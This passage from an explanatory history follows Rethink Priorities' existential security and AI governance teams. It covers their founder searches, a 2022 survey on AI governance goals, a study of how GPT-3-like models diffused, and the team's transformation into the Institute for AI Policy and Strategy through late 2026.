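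The evidence about founders is weaker. For the US policy project, the team found few candidates with the knowledge it wanted, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation it had hoped would suggest people, had fewer strong leads than expected. But Snodin pointed out that this was the team's only full search and that it couldn't offer much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced people. The team was offering a few months' pay at a junior researcher's rate, so the apparent shortage of founders may partly reflect how little it could pay.

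Several promising founders who were already well connected in effective altruism had also approached the team for help. The team wasn't able to do much for them, though by Snodin's account it didn't try very hard. When another commenter asked how many good opportunities were left for new organisations, Snodin replied that there were possibly lots, if each had a well-suited founding team and support, but that "well-suited" might be a high bar.

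### Choosing ideas differently

Finding good projects had also been harder than expected. The team spent many hours on ideas it eventually rejected. At least once, a fairly thorough check suggested a gap in a field that the team later found was crowded.

Snodin came to think that the weighted scoring model hadn't been the best way to choose projects. In the comments, Snodin recalled that its results had not differed much from the team's initial intuitions. The scorers also had a limited understanding of what each project would involve, so there was little reason to expect the scores to add much.

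Snodin would rather have put more effort into understanding the views of the people at the centre of work on AI risk, or have learned one area well, such as US AI policy, before looking for projects in it. Either would also have helped the team work out what kind of founder a project needed. Snodin recognised that relying on central figures risks bias and groupthink, but thought their knowledge more than made up for it. This may be right, but it leaves less for a generalist team to contribute. If insiders already know which projects are needed, the hard part is finding people to run them, and funders doubted the team could do that.

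The team planned to look at other ways of supporting important projects, such as running them inside RP. Snodin was stepping down as leader but said this hadn't caused the change. RP continued to provide administration for projects whose founders had their own ideas, and by the end of 2025 it had supported 15, with direct costs of $19.7 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*.

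The Existential Security Team did not last long. A reader of the annual summary by Rethink Priorities (2023) noticed that RP no longer listed any existential security staff, and learned that the former members were working "under a new banner". Open Philanthropy's $2.1 million grant to RP in January 2024 was still meant to support existential security, among other programmes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — General Support (2024)*.

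## The AI governance team and its change into a think tank

The General Longtermism team lost its expected funder when FTX collapsed, but the AI Governance and Strategy team still had funding from Open Philanthropy. The wishes of Open Philanthropy and other organisations in the field continued to shape the AI team's priorities, as did the team's own view of what mattered most.

Rethink Priorities kept much of the team's 2022 work private, either because publishing it might be dangerous or because the team had written it quickly for one reader and didn't think it worth adapting for others. The team also helped the Centre for the Governance of AI, another research organisation, build a platform where people in the field could share unpublished documents.

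Open Philanthropy was also RP's main consultancy client, and RP most often tried to achieve impact by influencing it. RP recognised the risk that much of the effort would be wasted if a funder didn't change its thinking or decisions in response to the research.

By June 2023, Michael Aird was leading the team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni, according to Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). The 2022 review doesn't name the team's leaders. Aird, who had been a high-school mathematics teacher a little over three years earlier, guessed that the team made up about 10% of its field and said "That's not good," meaning that far too few people were working on the problem.

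### A survey on what to aim for

People who worried about AI risk often disagreed about which changes would reduce it. They called such changes intermediate goals, which were more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project. Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey on these goals, and RP developed it with Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser.

In October and November 2022 the team sent the survey to 229 people it believed knew the subject well, and 107 (47%) replied. The report came out in March 2023 as *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* by MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), the forum names of Aird and Max Räuker. Respondents rated 53 goals from −3 to 3 by how worried or excited they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on each for at least five years. They also suggested their own goals and estimated the arrival date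 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Aird reported a median estimate of roughly 2042.

On the podcast, Aird listed these goals among the most popular:

- securing and monitoring very large clusters of AI chips around the world
- convincing more people at leading AI companies in democracies that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous
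- getting the US or UK government to spend more on security features in AI chips
- improving coordination among the top few AI companies
- making conflict between great powers less likely

Respondents disliked more government spending on general AI research and development. The team had expected this, but some people were pursuing such goals in the hope of reducing risk, and the team wanted to be able to show them that most of the field disagreed. Respondents also suggested their own goals, including independent audits of AI companies and slower progress in AI capabilities.

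Aird recalled that the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With 107 answers, each average has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so small differences in rank mean little. With that spread, a goal that averaged 1, or "a little excited", would still have received a negative score from about one respondent in eight, if the answers roughly followed a bell curve. Respondents were only moderately confident that further research or debate wouldn't change their answers.

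A goal's value also depends on what Aird called a theory of victory, a broad plan for how humanity might get through the development of advanced AI safely. One such plan is an international system of monitoring and enforcement. Another is for the United States and its allies to use their power to prevent unsafe development. Others rely on cooperation between companies, on a single company building a safe system that helps end the danger, or on many partial safeguards.

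Aird suggested weighting the theories and then asking how much each goal or action would help or harm each one. Suppose someone gives the American plan a weight of 20% and the international one 15%. With invented scores, US export controls on chips get +3 for the American plan but −3 for the international one, because they increase tension with China. Their weighted total is 0.15. Technology for tracking chips gets +2 for both plans, for a total of 0.70. If the two weights are swapped, export controls fall to −0.15 and chip tracking stays at 0.70. But the survey didn't ask people to rate the goals separately under each theory, so readers can't tell which plan people had in mind when they rated a goal highly.

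The results are a useful record of opinion in a small field, but weaker evidence about which goals would work. RP chose whom to ask, more than half of those people did not reply, and many respondents probably worked for groups that Open Philanthropy funded or might fund. Some people also doubt that a survey is the right method, and would prefer careful reasoning backwards from a desired outcome. Aird mostly presented the report as an overview for people who already knew the basics, and two training programmes put it on their reading lists.

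The survey also dated quickly, because respondents answered before the collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of its authors warned that later readers might notice "odd omissions" because these events had opened new policy opportunities. Governments have since set up AI safety institutes, and AI risks are now a normal subject of public debate. The interest in chips has lasted better, and the team's successor still works on export controls and security features built into hardware.

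The team was cautious about sharing the findings, so readers at first had to request access to a folder and follow rules about passing on its contents. In July 2023, Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the risks of sharing it seemed smaller relative to the benefits than before, and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users.

### How GPT-3 spread

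Ben Cottier studied how advances in AI spread between developers. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from late 2022, covers OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models. Rethink Priorities says Cottier did most of the research during a fellowship with the AI team.

A developer can get such a model in several ways. The original developer may publish it, or another group may train an identical design from scratch. Cottier found that groups more often made a fairly small change to a known method and got a comparable or better model. Two groups can also have the same idea independently. Cottier left out theft and leaks, which didn't seem to have played a part up to then.

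OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but it took 23 months for anyone to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3. Meta did so with OPT-175B, and let researchers apply to download it. Cottier estimated that the copy cost much less than the original:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (90% interval: $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
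| Total computing cost, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain part of the fall, as those Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. More methods and software were also public by then. Computing power was still the main obstacle for most developers. In Cottier's model of an average project, it cost 16 times as much as labour, with a 90% interval from 3 to 81 times.

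Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thought they were held back by not realising how useful these models were or how predictably they improved with size. He estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another group would have made the same discoveries in about six months, though possibly anywhere from one to 18.

Cottier therefore thought that people who wanted to slow the spread of dangerous models should focus on how the models were developed, and especially on access to computing power. Even the largest deployment that seemed viable would have cost only about 20% as much in computing as developing the model, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%. Cottier also suggested that companies share fewer large datasets and talk privately about the risks of publishing important insights, but wanted more study before anyone acted on these proposals.

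The cost figures are rough, and the 23-month gap comes from a single successful copy of GPT-3. Another group, EleutherAI, had tried and failed. Still, the study explains a mechanism that policymakers can use, because large clusters of chips are easier to restrict than ideas.

In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Anyone can now download far better models, and by late 2026 the best of these were Chinese and some months behind the leading ones. Cottier had also given a 70% chance that the top three developers would become more secretive about language models. Consistent with this, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training details in March 2023. The estimate of running costs may have held up less well, because AI agents that work on a task for hours use far more computing power than the text generation and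 coding help Cottier had in mind.

### A retreat, and help for Epoch

In September 2022 the team gathered about 35 researchers and practitioners for the Long-term AI Strategy Retreat. Ashwin Acharya of the AI team and Alex Lintz, an affiliate, organised it, with help from RP's Special Projects team. Before the retreat, the organisers surveyed participants on their views, held seminars to give them a common background and did research to clarify the main ideas.

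In an exit survey, participants on average rated the retreat many times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time, and wanted another within 6 to 12 months. People often leave a good retreat enthusiastic, so these ratings may overstate its value. RP reported that participants had formed discussion groups and approached others about new projects, but it didn't publish a later check on what they had done differently.

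Aird recalled that AI strategists at a conference that September, evidently this retreat, were very enthusiastic about work on computing power. The retreat took place a month before the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, so the interest in chips shown in the survey wasn't just a reaction to the restrictions. But some people probably both attended the retreat and answered the survey, so the two are not fully independent evidence of that interest.

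The team also supported and advised Epoch, the AI forecasting group that RP sponsored. RP doesn't describe the advice or what difference it made.

### Fewer subjects and shorter reports

In 2022 the team had spread itself across many subjects, including rewards for people who find safety problems in AI systems, international agreements and a database of policies the US government might adopt. By June 2023 it had 11 staff and had narrowed its work to four areas. Aird and El-Dakhakhni led the team, and the other nine worked in these groups:

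| Area | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | 2, with a third being recruited | Effects of US export controls, and ways to limit dangerous uses through the chips themselves |
| China | 1 | AI developments in China and relations with the West, including unofficial diplomacy |
| Lab governance | 3 | Safety measures that leading AI companies could adopt at once, and stricter ones for later |
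| US regulation | 3 | Advice to think tanks, technical organisations and government bodies that already had influence |

The team also began to favour short reports and briefings. The lab governance group, for example, planned to publish new recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August. Each person would normally have only one major task at a time.

Aird's main reason was that governments and the public had become concerned about AI faster than the team had expected. Major domestic regulation now looked more achievable, so Aird thought the team should pay somewhat more attention to governments and somewhat less to companies. Events were also moving fast enough to make long strategic studies out of date, so he thought the team should spend more time on particular decisions and on promoting proposals it already thought were good. It would still spend most of its effort working out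 which proposals were best.

Aird wrote this list of lessons quickly, left out most of the reasoning and warned that others on the team might disagree. Most of the changes were small or moderate, and the team might later reverse some of them. The list is therefore best read as one leader's explanation at the time. The survey does support at least one of the lessons, since events had made parts of it outdated before the report came out.

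At about the same time, Aird warned on the Hear This Idea podcast against chasing every political opening, like schoolchildren who all run after the ball and leave nobody in position. This list is in some tension with that warning. Four specialised groups were a reasonable compromise, although the China group had only one member, who could hardly cover everything that mattered about AI there.

### The launch of IAPS

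The team then became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced that RP had launched the think tank. Neither organisation dated its announcement, but IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* described work planned for 2024, which suggests late 2023. Peter Wildeford co-founded both RP and IAPS.

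IAPS started with three teams, on AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. It no longer had a separate team for lab governance. The announcement also mentions "the above four areas", perhaps a leftover from an earlier draft. IAPS planned to continue combining long research projects with quick answers for decision-makers, and to keep some of its work private.

Open Philanthropy had originally paid for research under contract, but it now gave IAPS $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs, including the development of its researchers. It probably made this grant in January 2024, since it mentioned support from that month when it gave another $828,049 for the same purposes in April. The two grants total about $3.7 million, roughly six times the original contract. Money for running costs leaves a think tank freer to choose its own subjects than a research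 contract does, but IAPS still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which had been its main client.

RP had also stopped listing staff under AI governance. The reader who noticed that its existential security staff were missing asked whether all such work would now happen in outside projects. RP replied that some continued in its Worldview Investigations Team, which studies broad questions about how to set priorities. The rest happened in projects RP supported, which together had more than 50 staff working on AI. RP still helped these groups with fundraising, communications and strategy. Donors who wanted to support one of them had to say so, because RP didn't pass on its unrestricted donations.

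People from both longtermism teams later worked at IAPS. El-Dakhakhni and Zoe Williams came from the AI team, and Renan Araújo had worked on the General Longtermism team and its successor.

### How separate IAPS is from RP

IAPS has its own name, leaders and research agenda, but it had not become a legally independent charity. In April 2026, its website described it as fiscally sponsored by RP and accountable to RP's board. RP's operations department handled its administration. RP had begun in a similar way, as part of Rethink Charity, but had left after about two years.

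IAPS describes itself as intellectually independent and refuses money from for-profit organisations. This policy avoids one obvious conflict of interest, since IAPS studies AI companies. It doesn't make IAPS independent of RP's board or of its philanthropic funders, though that alone doesn't mean anyone interferes with its research.

### IAPS and RP in late 2026

Jenny Marron became executive director in the second half of 2025, after about a year as director of policy and engagement. Marron had previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. According to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*, Wildeford moved from chief advisory executive to chief strategy officer. El-Dakhakhni became the director leading the compute policy team, Williams became managing director, and Araújo became director of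 programs, responsible for training, events and building up the field. Aird was not among the leaders named.

By November 2026, according to IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, its home page, the institute worked on three subjects:

- frontier security, which includes cyberattacks, autonomous systems and preparation for AI emergencies
- compute policy, which includes the enforcement of export controls and the security of chip supplies
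- international strategy, which includes competition between the United States and China

IAPS gave no staff numbers there and announced no change in its legal status. Compute and China had remained central since 2023, but IAPS now presented much of its work in terms of US national security. Its current proposals included plans to deal with foreign cloud access to advanced American chips and to direct automated research towards safety and security. Marron's appointment fits this direction, as does Aird's 2023 advice to build connections outside the team's existing network.

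In an advertisement apparently from late 2026, RP sought an AI Strategy Team Lead for "applied strategy, research, or programmatic work" on reducing existential risk from AI. RP therefore seems to want a dedicated AI team again, about three years after its previous one became IAPS. The new team could take up broader questions about existential risk that don't fit easily into a think tank focused on Washington, but it could also compete with IAPS for some of the same researchers and funders.
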